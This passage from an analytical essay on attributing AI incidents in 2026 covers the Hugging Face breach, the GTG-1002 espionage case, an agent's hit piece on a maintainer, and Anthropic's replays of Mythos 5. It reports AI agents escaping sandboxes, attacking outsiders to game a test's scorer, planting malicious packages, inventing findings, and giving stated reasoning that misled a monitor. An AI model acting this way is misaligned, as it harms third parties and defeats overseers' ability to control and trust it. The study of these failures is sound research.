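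Within days the agent's operator came forward anonymously, described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software, and denied ordering the post or reading it in advance. Shambaugh analyses this account in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator's messages to the agent were mostly five to ten words long, and when the agent reported comments on its code, the usual reply was "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's personality file, a page of plain English, described it as a "scientific programming God" and included the line "Don't stand down". After the post drew complaints, the operator advised the agent to act more professionally but left it running, and it stayed active for six days after the post appeared.

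Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. The rejected code, the attack and a later apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, and he thinks the long posts appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written them by hand. But outsiders can check only what the agent did on GitHub. They cannot verify the operator, who could have invented the story.

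Even the 75 percent covers two possible causes. The operator may have written the combative lines in the personality file, in which case Shambaugh attributes the result to "negligence / apathy". Or the agent may have added them itself, since the file contained an invitation to edit it, and that would be closer to misalignment. The operator claims not to know when the line "Don't stand down" appeared.

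The operator's confession therefore showed that a person was responsible, but not that they had the intent that misuse requires. Most likely, somebody was careless with an agent, which is negligence by a user. The AI Incident Database lists both an unknown person and MJ Rathbun itself as the alleged deployers in *Incident 1373*. Shambaugh thinks the degree of autonomy makes little difference to most people, because personalised harassment is now easy to produce and hard to trace either way. That is true for the victim, but the distinction matters for any remedy, because the law can punish someone who orders an attack, whereas punishing someone who merely pays no attention requires a duty to supervise.

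### Reasonably foreseeable misuse

The European Union's AI Act (2024) includes a category between intended use and unforeseeable abuse, called "reasonably foreseeable misuse". This means using an AI system outside its intended purpose in a way that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, providers of those systems will have to assess the risks of both intended use and this kind of misuse, and take measures against them.

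This definition weakens misuse as a defence because the provider sets the intended purpose, through its instructions and advertising, but can't decide what is foreseeable. Adding another prohibition to the terms of use doesn't remove the duty to plan for people who will ignore it. A regulator would ask whether the company should have expected the behaviour and what it did in response, and OpenAI's argument about its terms in *Raine* doesn't address either question. A company could still point to misuse if the user did something bizarre or put great effort into defeating sensible precautions.

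The Act's high-risk category consists mostly of particular uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, so a general chatbot will often fall outside it. Regulators enforce the Act, which doesn't itself award compensation to injured people.

The Act also places few duties on the people whom the misuse explanation blames. A "deployer" has obligations under the Act, but a person who uses an AI system privately is not one. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) note this in *Whose Risks Count?* when explaining how they classified AI incidents. They contrast it with the AI Incident Database, which lists as deployers both Meta and hackers who exploited one of its AI systems. If MJ Rathbun's operator was a hobbyist, the Act's duties for deployers would not apply, although defamation law still might.

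### Identifying, watching and restricting users

If users are the main danger, companies need to know who they are. The second ChatGPT account in the Tumbler Ridge case shows that a ban achieves little if the user can register again. Stricter identity checks would help, but someone would still have to connect a banned user's accounts. According to the province's complaint, OpenAI already held the user's name, email and internet addresses for both accounts.

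A company that monitors its users must decide when to call the police. OpenAI's privacy policy allowed it to share personal data with authorities to protect the public, but left the decision to the company. The Government of British Columbia (2026) wants standards for all of Canada with "clear reporting thresholds". If the threshold is low, the police would receive thousands of reports about people who will never hurt anyone, and people in distress might not confide in a chatbot. But a high threshold would repeat the June 2025 decision not to call the police. Users can also evade monitoring, as the matplotlib operator did by switching between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

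Developers can also restrict dangerous abilities, such as advanced hacking, to customers they have vetted. None of these measures works on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own computers. Developers can't monitor or ban the users of these models, so the people most worried about misuse want limits on which models companies may release this way. Such limits would favour companies that keep their models on their own servers.

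Criminal penalties are the most direct remedy, but they require a living, identifiable offender. Raine and the Tumbler Ridge shooter are dead, and the matplotlib operator is anonymous. This helps explain why injured people seek a remedy from the developer even when a user clearly did wrong. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, has asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that prosecutors can hold AI companies accountable for crimes arising from their technology.

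Developers would gain most if the public accepted misuse as the cause, because only the limits on open-weight models would restrict what they may build. Police forces and companies that sell identity checks would also gain, while ordinary users would lose privacy. Safety advocates worried about agents that act without instructions would gain very little. For example, the user in the Hugging Face attack was OpenAI, which would have passed any identity check.

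## The case for a foreign adversary as the cause

An intelligence service would pass most identity checks, because it can give its officers false names, rented servers and working bank cards. Courts can't reach such a culprit, so only another government can respond, and it won't if everyone has already blamed the incident on a bad update. Engineers would then fix the update while the intruder still had access to the system.

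Wrongly blaming a foreign state can be worse than missing its involvement. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, somebody broke into several American military computers, and senior officials suspected Iraq. The investigation, called Solar Sunrise, led within weeks to two Californian teenagers and a young Israeli. Because either mistake could do so much damage, investigators have good reason to check early whether a foreign state was involved, even when it probably wasn't.

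### GTG-1002

If Anthropic is right about a campaign it detected in mid-September 2025, states use AI agents for espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign "with high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack about thirty technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

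The operators chose the targets and built software that split each intrusion into small tasks that each looked legitimate. They also claimed to work for real cybersecurity firms and to be testing defences. Claude then mapped the networks, found flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen credentials and sorted the data it took by its value to an intelligence service.

Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. In one example from Anthropic's full report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

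These percentages measure labour and are a poor guide to responsibility. People picked the victims, approved each move from reconnaissance to attack, and decided which data to take. GTG-1002 is therefore a case of misuse, with a government behind it if the attribution is correct. It differs greatly from the Hugging Face attack, in which nobody approved anything. Claude also overstated and sometimes invented findings, such as credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

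Several security researchers doubted the account. Kevin Beaumont complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, that other defenders could look for in their own systems. Dan Tentler, who founded the security firm Phobos Group, was skeptical that attackers could get so much more cooperation from these models than everyone else does. In 2026, agents carried out longer intrusions without any human help, which largely answers Tentler's objection.

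Beaumont's objection still stands, and it matters most for Anthropic's claim of a Chinese link, for which the company sets out no evidence. Anthropic says the group relied mostly on free, widely available tools, which makes the link harder to check because investigators often recognise a state's hackers by the software they write themselves. It also says the campaign reached a scale normally associated with states, but concludes that less experienced and less well-funded groups may now be able to mount similar attacks. If so, scale is no longer much of a reason to suspect a state.

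Anthropic may well have better evidence than it published. It could see the accounts, and publishing the clues would teach the group which mistakes to avoid. It notified the authorities and shared information with some of those affected. But outsiders have to trust its attribution, and its announcement contained at least one careless claim. Anthropic first wrote that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second".

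### What "high confidence" means

American intelligence agencies grade attributions as high, moderate or low confidence. *A Guide to Cyber Attribution*, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2018, reserves high confidence for evidence that is beyond reasonable doubt and leaves no reasonable alternative. Moderate confidence requires clear and convincing evidence, with only a circumstantial case that anyone else was responsible. Low confidence means that more than half the evidence points one way, but there are significant gaps. A private company can use the same words more loosely, and Anthropic doesn't define them.

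Investigators may assign several levels of confidence to one incident, because attribution has several stages. They may identify the machine an attack came from, then the person or group using it, then the government that gave the order. In the invented hospital case, they might be highly confident that somebody in a particular city altered the drug reference file but have almost no idea who was paying that person. A headline that names a country usually reports only the last stage, where the evidence tends to be weakest.

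The American guide tells analysts to look at an attacker's habits, infrastructure, malicious software and intent. An AI agent makes all of these less informative.

An AI agent can be harder to trace than a human attacker, who keeps office hours, misspells words and reuses favourite commands. The agent works through the weekend, and many of its habits come from training, so they are the same whoever runs the model. Its infrastructure can also be anonymous. According to Hugging Face, the agents that attacked it worked from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes and kept moving their control system between public services. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks, quoted in SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, describes them as "hopping between hiding spots". Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) adds that the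 company had to separate the real attack from decoy activity in its logs.

An agent can also write new software for each job, which leaves investigators with nothing to match against older attacks. Even a match can mislead them. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics contained forged clues pointing to North Korea, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Technical skill is also a weaker clue to an attacker's identity than it used to be. Matt Suiche, an engineer at the security company Tolmo, says in Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026) that his company's agents already achieve similar results without the latest models.

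Apparent intent may be the most misleading clue. The agents stole cloud credentials and copied private code, as a spy would. Outsiders studying the thefts were unlikely to guess that the agents were trying to find out how a test was scored.

In July, OpenAI identified the cause from its own records and published it. An intelligence service would have had similar records but kept them secret. In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic could watch the attackers because they used a model it hosted. If they had downloaded an open-weight model and run it themselves, no AI company could have watched them.

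### Five days without a culprit

From 16 to 21 July 2026, the public knew that an AI agent had broken into Hugging Face but didn't know who had launched it. China would have been easy to blame. The Chinese company Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that alarmed many people in Silicon Valley and Washington. Hugging Face thought the attacker might be running an unrestricted open-weight model, and Chinese companies made several of the best open-weight models.

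No prominent person or organisation appears to have publicly blamed China or any other foreign state. Hugging Face named no suspect in its disclosure, but it hired outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) noted that Hugging Face had not publicly attributed the attack, and mentioned state hackers only as starting to develop similar tools. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* refers to "days of speculation" before OpenAI's admission, but doesn't say who was suspected. After the admission, Geo News reported that three US government offices responsible for cybersecurity, including the National Security Agency, had not immediately responded to requests for comment.

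Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wrongly assumed that somebody was behind the attack. He told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that the company had probably caught it "before the initiating humans were put in the loop". His mistake was understandable, because earlier that month the security company Sysdig had described what it called the first completely autonomous ransomware attack, and ransomware is usually a business. But his assumption pointed to misuse by criminals, and he named no country.

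This restraint is mildly encouraging, but it was easy to show when the damage was limited and the mystery lasted less than a week. Hugging Face also had commercial reasons to be careful about accusing China. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads from its site over the past year, according to company figures cited in *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

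### A Chinese model in the investigation

China entered the argument that week as the source of a tool used to investigate the attack. Hugging Face had first tried to analyse the attack with leading models hosted by other companies. This required submitting thousands of real attack commands, which the providers' safety filters blocked because they couldn't distinguish an investigator's requests from an attacker's. Hugging Face then downloaded GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, and ran it on its own machines. The model processed a log of more than 17,000 events in hours, a job that Hugging Face said would usually take days, without sending the stolen credentials in the log outside the company.

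David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, responded that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. "We're only making ourselves less competitive," he wrote in a post that Forlini quotes. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, takes the opposite view in CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. He would keep the filters and give vetted defenders controlled access to stronger abilities. OpenAI did something similar after the attack when it admitted Hugging Face to a programme for trusted security users.

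Hugging Face was more cautious than most people who cited it, writing in its disclosure that the experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Many headlines also exaggerated what GLM-5.2 had done. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* concludes that the model mostly helped to investigate the attack afterwards, although Hugging Face's head of machine learning had told CNBC that the model helped the company contain the attack quickly. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who read both long reports published in August, found no evidence that open models provided significant defence during the attack.

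Chinese models were also presented as a danger. Axios reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models. Justin Sherman opposes sorting models into good and bad by country, but in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (2026) he accepts much of the case for restricting Chinese ones, including that they could contain backdoors (hidden flaws that somebody can exploit later) and that they undercut American competitors. But he points out that a ban would have left Hugging Face with only the American models that had refused to help.

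Hugging Face's experience is a good argument against a hasty ban, but it proves less about Chinese models than it seems to. The company needed a capable model without a provider's filters in front of it. An American open-weight model might have worked, and so might a hosted model with vetted access. The episode is also a warning about attribution. Hugging Face, a New York company, used a Chinese model to investigate an attack by American agents, so traces of a Chinese model in an attacker's logs would be very weak evidence of the attacker's nationality.

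### How an incident becomes a matter of national survival

A government can treat an AI incident as foreign aggression without much evidence. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out a theory of how this happens, which they call securitization. Somebody with authority presents an issue as a threat to the existence of the nation, or of something else people value, so that exceptional measures seem justified. This is only a "securitizing move" until an audience accepts the claim. The speaker can then break rules that would otherwise apply, for example by acting in secret or without the usual debate.

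Suppose a national security adviser announced that a foreign intelligence service had altered the hospitals' drug file and that the country's health system was under attack. The adviser would have authority partly because few others had seen the intelligence. Legislators, journalists, hospitals and AI companies would have to decide whether to believe the claim without seeing the evidence. If they believed it, the government might classify the database logs, ban foreign models from hospitals overnight and excuse domestic developers from safety tests that slowed them down. The software supplier would still have stopped paying a pharmacist to review dose changes, but anyone who raised this would seem to be missing the point.

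The theory explains how a threat comes to be accepted but does not address whether it is real. Although the foreign service did alter the file in this example, the exceptional measures would still draw attention away from four other conditions that were just as necessary for the harm.

Nothing in July went that far. Sacks was complaining about competitiveness, which is ordinary politics, and he wanted fewer restrictions on American companies. A better example came in June, when the administration used export controls to block distribution of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that somebody had got round Fable 5's safeguards on hacking. ETV Bharat's *Hugging Face Confirms AI Agent-Driven Data Breach, Sparking Cyber Guardrails Debate* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew both from public access until the government lifted the restrictions. Later scholars of securitization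 have argued that officials often securitize an issue this way, by using routine powers without a dramatic speech to the nation. The June controls also restricted an American company, so domestic developers can't count on gaining when a government starts to treat AI as a security matter.

### Controls, secrecy and speed

If a foreign state were accepted as the cause, the government would probably tighten export controls on chips and models and restrict what developers publish about their systems and accidents. It would also come under pressure to speed up national AI development. Forlini reports that some venture capitalists and policy analysts already think an emphasis on safety is holding the United States back against China, and a foreign attack would give them their strongest argument yet.

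Besides the intelligence agencies and defence contractors, AI companies would gain, because they could ask the state to be patient with their mistakes and to help with security. Safety advocates who want to slow development would be in a very weak position, since opponents could portray any pause as a concession to the attacker. Secrecy would also hurt these advocates, because most of what outsiders know about the incidents of 2026 comes from reports that companies chose to publish, and a government that thought such reports were useful to an enemy would discourage companies from publishing them.

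A country that wrongly blamed a foreign adversary for an incident caused by a misaligned agent might respond by building more powerful agents faster, with less outside scrutiny. That would make another incident more likely.

### Shared risk and the incident channel

An agent that escapes from a test can attack a target in any country, whatever its developer's government intended. OpenAI's agent entered an Australian government portal in June. If it had entered a Chinese one, Beijing would have found an American company's agent in its systems and had no way of knowing that nobody had sent it. The American and Chinese governments therefore each have a selfish reason to want the other's laboratories to be careful, and to want a fast way of explaining an accident, so fear of a foreign rival doesn't have to lead to a race.

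Nuclear rivals came to a similar conclusion. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, because neither wanted to start a war over a mistake.

Some Chinese coverage of the Hugging Face attack was compatible with this approach. ChinaTalk describes a report in *Science and Technology Daily*, a newspaper published by China's science ministry, as strongly worded but neutral and technical. The newspaper stressed that no human had instructed the agents to attack. State-led social media accounts were less restrained and promoted hashtags about OpenAI losing control of its model. ChinaTalk believes Beijing expects such threats to reach China eventually but doesn't yet regard them as urgent. In the United States, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called for international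 cooperation, among other measures, after OpenAI's admission.

On 25 September, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. In its statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned their next exchange for November at the latest.

A channel of this kind can't carry a warning until the developer discovers the problem. OpenAI took a week and a half to learn that its agents were behind the Hugging Face attack, and almost two months to find the Medicare breach. False explanations are also a bigger problem here than they were for the nuclear agreement. After July 2026, "our agent escaped from a test" is a believable excuse, and a government that had ordered an attack could offer it through the channel. The other side would need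 a way to check the claim, such as access to the laboratory's records, which neither government is likely to grant easily.

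## Whether evidence can separate one cause from another

A foreign government with access to a laboratory's records could probably tell which system had carried out an attack. It might still not be able to settle the cause, because a serious incident usually has several causes of different kinds. Researchers who sort AI incidents into categories repeatedly run into this problem. Anthropic also ran into it, publishing two different diagnoses of the same attacks within six weeks.

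### Accident, misuse and structure

Researchers long divided the risks of AI into misuse, in which a person uses a system unethically, and accidents, in which a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that both categories tend to cover only the last step in a causal chain. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which means also examining the incentives and competitive pressures that made the last step likely. They write that with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set it off. The cause of a risk would be structural if replacing the malicious user or the careless engineer left the risk much the same.

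In their example, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the brake off. They feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. The crash was an accident, but a better vision system would not have prevented it.

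This scheme is too coarse for the incidents of 2026. Misalignment, malfunction and most negligence all count as accidents, so nearly the whole argument about the Hugging Face attack falls within one category. Calling something an accident doesn't settle who is to blame either, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Structural causes such as competition affect every leading developer all the time, so they help explain why such incidents happen, but not why agents attacked one company on one weekend in July.

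### How incident databases code a cause

People who keep incident databases have to reduce long causal chains to labels. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a report from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses six. Three cover intentional harm: systems designed to do harm, misuse of other systems, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are failures of the AI itself, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", in which a working system does damage because somebody put it in the wrong setting. An incident can have more than one label.

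Hoffmann tested the labels on 200 incidents drawn at random from the AI Incident Database. Failures of the AI contributed to 89 of them. In 48 cases she couldn't tell whether somebody had misused an ordinary system or built a harmful one, because outsiders rarely know which model was involved. She notes that intention is a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard in the middle, but her scheme divides harms only into intentional and unintentional, with no separate label for negligence. Where the evidence doesn't show intent, she codes the harm as unintentional. That rule is fair, but it partly accounts for her finding that most incidents are unintentional.

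Other researchers allow only one label per incident. Allmendinger and colleagues had two language models assign each of 9,001 incidents to one of 24 types of risk. The models' labels agreed closely, scoring 0.88 to 0.90 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that the models applied the codebook consistently, but not that each incident had only one cause, because the codebook allowed only one label. Both are Claude models, so they may share mistakes, although the larger one agreed closely with a human on a sample of 100 incidents.

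How a study defines a cause can determine how often it finds that cause. de Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, found that misaligned AI caused 83 percent of the workplace incidents they studied. They call a system misaligned if its traits differed from those workers wanted, for instance if it was imaginative when workers wanted it to be practical. They then asked whether each incident would still have occurred if the system had had the preferred trait. When a chatbot invents court cases for a lawyer, this test clearly identifies misalignment as a cause. But it also identifies the lawyer's failure to check the cases as a cause, so a researcher who asked about human carelessness could find it in most of these incidents too. The 83 percent figure is useful to designers of office software but provides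 almost no information about agents that break out of a sandbox.

### Anthropic changes its diagnosis

On 30 July Anthropic judged its first three incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It reasoned that Claude had been wrongly told that it had no internet access, and that test environments of this kind often contain realistic details, so such details were not clear evidence that a target was real. It also noted that none of the models had pursued a goal of its own, and that the newest had stopped by itself once it realised it was attacking a real company. Anthropic conceded that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour.

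On 9 September Anthropic withdrew this judgement. It now saw two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which the model read evidence selectively to justify what it was doing. The other was recklessness, in which the model kept trying to finish the task even when that could cause harm. The company regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

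Most of the new evidence came from experiments on the case of Mythos 5, the model that had published a malicious software package. In the original run, the model kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run separately, and the copies judged 79 percent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly identified such signs only three times, in about 1 percent of its actions. The model could evidently recognise the real internet but seldom did so while it had a task to finish.

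The researchers also replayed parts of the run. They stopped the record at a chosen point, changed something in it and let the model continue many times. When they added signs of a real system just before Mythos 5 committed itself to the malicious package, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 percent to 88 percent. The share in which it went on to act outside the sandbox stayed at about 45 percent. This is strong evidence against the July explanation, because if a mistaken belief had caused the attack, weakening the belief should have made the attack less likely.

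When the record included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued with the upload as planned, though in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder of which systems it was allowed to touch stopped it 90 percent of the time when that was the last thing it had read, but only 40 percent of the time when three turns of its own activity followed the reminder. Part of what Anthropic calls bias may therefore be a tendency to continue what the model has already started, as the company suspects.

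The other models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company and assumed it had permission. In replays, the model touched the site in about 69 percent of runs. A notice forbidding access cut that share to 23 percent, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero, but a record showing that the company had existed for years made no difference. The internal research model's decision to stop, one of Anthropic's reasons for optimism in July, was unusual. When the researchers replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of runs.

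The fourth incident, which Anthropic has studied less closely, looks more like a fault. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that the task was impossible and tried to end it, but a misconfiguration in Anthropic's software prevented this. The model tried seven more times before the session ended, but between attempts it broke into a third party's machine.

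Anthropic still says the proximate cause was the configuration error that left the connection open, and it believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. But it no longer considers that error a sufficient explanation. A company has little to gain from saying publicly that its models are misaligned, so the revision deserves some extra trust. However, the same post reports that the newest models, which Anthropic sells, behave better than Mythos 5. Claude models also graded most of the results, because there were too many for staff to check by hand.

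### Re-enacting the attacks

A handful of runs can't show how often a model would behave this way, so Anthropic built simulations of the incidents. In the main one, an automated auditor gives a model a hacking exercise whose only solution lies outside the permitted targets, on a realistic but fake internet. The auditor simulates the rest of the world and tries to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic counted how many of 150 runs included at least one severely harmful act, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. A second set of simulations used ordinary programming jobs that a model couldn't finish without probing or breaking its sandbox.

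| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Attempted sandbox escape |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 stands out in the hacking exercise, which supports the view that something about the model contributed to its incident. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its released models in every simulation, but the table shows that Sonnet 4.6 tried to escape more often. Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company, caused severe harm less often than either of the newest models. A model's rank also depends on the situation, so an investigator can't treat these figures as a single measure of how misaligned the model is.

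A third simulation reproduced parts of the attack on Hugging Face. None of the eight released models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat for rewards did so in 38 percent of runs. Since ordinary Opus 4.8 never did, the comparison comes close to isolating a single cause. It shows that such training can cause an attack in a simplified setting. It doesn't show that such training caused the real one, because OpenAI's models and training were different.

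All these simulations share a flaw that is hard to remove, which is that the model can recognise them as fake. Whenever Mythos 5 did severe harm in the hacking exercise, it had written, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake. In 76 percent of those runs it treated everything as simulated, and in the rest it accepted the machines as real but explained away the people as bots or actors. The newer models also did harm only after stating that the environment was a simulation. Researchers cannot responsibly let a model attack real people, so a model that detects the pretence and would behave better in a real situation will look worse than it is, and the simulation cannot distinguish it from a model that only uses the pretence as an excuse.

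Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause for the behaviour of Mythos 5, but it did find a decision that probably made it worse. It had trained two versions of the model, only one of which had practised on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, where the only rewarded response was to accept failure. The company suspected that these exercises made the model lazy, and its employees found the version trained without them much more usable. Its safety tests showed only a small difference between the two, so it released the more usable version. It now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. The misalignment in Mythos 5 was partly the result of a reasonable-looking choice by people who wanted a better product, a pattern also found in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example of Uber's brake.

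### Why the shares exceed 100 percent

Rates like these do not measure how much of the harm each cause produced. If a company ran the hacking exercise 100 times with each model on an open internet connection, and the models behaved as they did in the simulation, Mythos 5 would do severe harm in 82 runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33. If the connection were properly closed, neither could harm an outsider.

| | Connection open | Connection closed |
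| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 82 harmful runs | 0 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33 harmful runs | 0 |

Starting from the top left, replacing the model prevents 49 of the 82 harmful runs, or about 60 percent, and closing the connection prevents all 82, or 100 percent. The two shares add up to 160 percent, so they cannot be portions of blame. The total exceeds 100 percent because the causes interact. Harm to outsiders requires both a model that attacks and a route to somebody it can attack, so the number of harmful runs is a product of the two factors. When either change would prevent the same harmful run, adding the shares counts that run twice.

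The order of the repairs also affects how credit is divided. If the company replaces the model first, the new model gets credit for preventing harm in 49 runs and the closed connection for the remaining 33. If it closes the connection first, the closed connection gets all the credit. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages over the possible orders and would assign 30 percent to the model and 70 percent to the connection. These shares depend on the replacement model. If the replacement is Sonnet 5, which did harm in 12 percent of runs, the model's share rises to about 43 percent. With a perfectly behaved replacement, it is exactly half. The evidence can't determine how good a model the company had a duty to use, so people can accept every figure in the table and still disagree about that duty.

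Considering more possible causes makes it harder to single one out. Anthropic found that the filters on its released models would have blocked all three incidents it tested. When the researchers gave the internal research model a permitted way to abandon a broken task, the model used it every time, within four turns of losing its target. So there is also a strong case for naming the missing filters or the missing exit as the cause.

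The example also depends on a closed connection staying closed. OpenAI's agents found their own way out, so the model's behaviour helped to create the opening, and the two causes were not separate.

### Confidence about who acted and why

Lemieux and Abouzeid, both at Georgetown University, avoid some of this trouble by rating their confidence in who acted separately from their confidence in what caused the incident. They rate their confidence in a cause as high only if a controlled comparison or independent corroboration supports it.

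Their table has 16 entries, some of which cover several incidents. Confidence about the actor is high in 14 of them, at least in part, but confidence about the reason is high in only one, an academic experiment on whether pricing agents collude. The Hugging Face attack, the Anthropic incidents and the AISI evaluation are all rated high for the actor and medium for the reason. In AISI's case, some prompts had mistakenly left agents with no permitted solution, which suggests a fault, but other agents misbehaved in the same way with correct instructions. The ratings are the judgements of two people working mainly from what developers published, but Anthropic's revision fits this pattern, since it changed only the explanation.

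The reason for the attack on Hugging Face is still disputed. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, Hugging Face's forensic investigators concluded that the agent had apparently inferred that solutions to the test were on the site and went there to cheat. Wijk and colleagues found instead that most of the agents wanted clues about a scorer that they wrongly expected to check their method, and OpenAI's account supports this finding. The accounts probably differ because Hugging Face could see what the agents did to its systems but not what they wrote to one another. Agents would steal the same credentials and search many of the same files whether they were looking for answers or for clues about scoring.

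Both accounts describe cheating, so neither supports blaming a foreign state or a malicious user. But the remedy depends on which account is right. If the agents wanted answers, keeping the answers out of reach might have removed their reason to attack. If they were worried about a hidden check, telling them accurately how the test was scored might have been enough. Some of the 700 agents may also have had one reason and some the other.

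Lemieux and Abouzeid tried to choose between rival theories of the incidents and found that the record usually fits both. Reward hacking explains the Hugging Face attack about as well as their preferred theory, in which agents turn to forbidden means when permitted ones fail. To test that theory, researchers would have to give agents matched sets of possible and impossible tasks under identical safeguards. Nobody can run that test on the events of July, though a company could run it cheaply in a simulation.

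### What a model's own explanation is worth

The transcripts include the reasons the agents wrote down as they worked. Lemieux and Abouzeid treat this reasoning as they would a person's account of his own misconduct, which may be sincere without giving the real motive. A model can leave out things that influenced it, and what it writes also depends on the text already in its context.

Anthropic's questioning of Mythos 5 shows how unstable such accounts can be. The researchers interrupted the record at many points to ask whether the model's actions might affect real systems. It admitted possible harm in 13 percent of ordinary answers and in 27 percent when they presented the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. When it admitted some risk and they asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56 percent of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions only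 7 percent. At least some of those answers can't have been honest reports of a belief.

However, a model's stated reasoning does sometimes affect what it does. The internal research model backed off in every replay when the researchers inserted a sentence into its reasoning stating that the situation was real, and in none when the inserted sentence stated that it was a simulation. Mythos 5, by contrast, could write that a target might be real and carry on as before. A reader with only the two transcripts could not tell which model's explanation to take seriously.

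A persuasive explanation can also mislead the systems that check on agents. One of Anthropic's monitors, a Claude model that reviews records after the fact, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the monitor also accepted Mythos 5's stated belief that it was in a simulation. When the researchers removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about half.

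Investigators can instead examine a model's internal activity, but the methods for doing so are immature. Anthropic used a tool that translates this activity into sentences. At 19 percent of the points where Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, the tool's output indicated that the environment was real. Anthropic calls this evidence weak because the tool sometimes invents things. The company still trusts the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions more than other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them.

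That advantage may not last. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which penalising a model during training for writing down bad intentions taught it to hide them while it continued to misbehave. If a developer responded to this summer's transcripts by training its agents not to write such passages, the next investigators could face agents that attack outsiders and give innocent reasons for it.

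## Who holds the evidence about what caused an incident

Anthropic could test its first explanation, and then withdraw it, because it had the transcripts, the models and the training records. In September Anthropic published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so outsiders can now check the company's interpretation of it. Repeating the replays would be much harder for them, because they would need a copy of Mythos 5 without the public version's filters. They can't repeat the replays on the internal research model at all.

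A finding about cause draws on several kinds of evidence, and the developer usually holds most of them.

| Evidence | Who usually holds it | What it helps to establish | What outsiders can do without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
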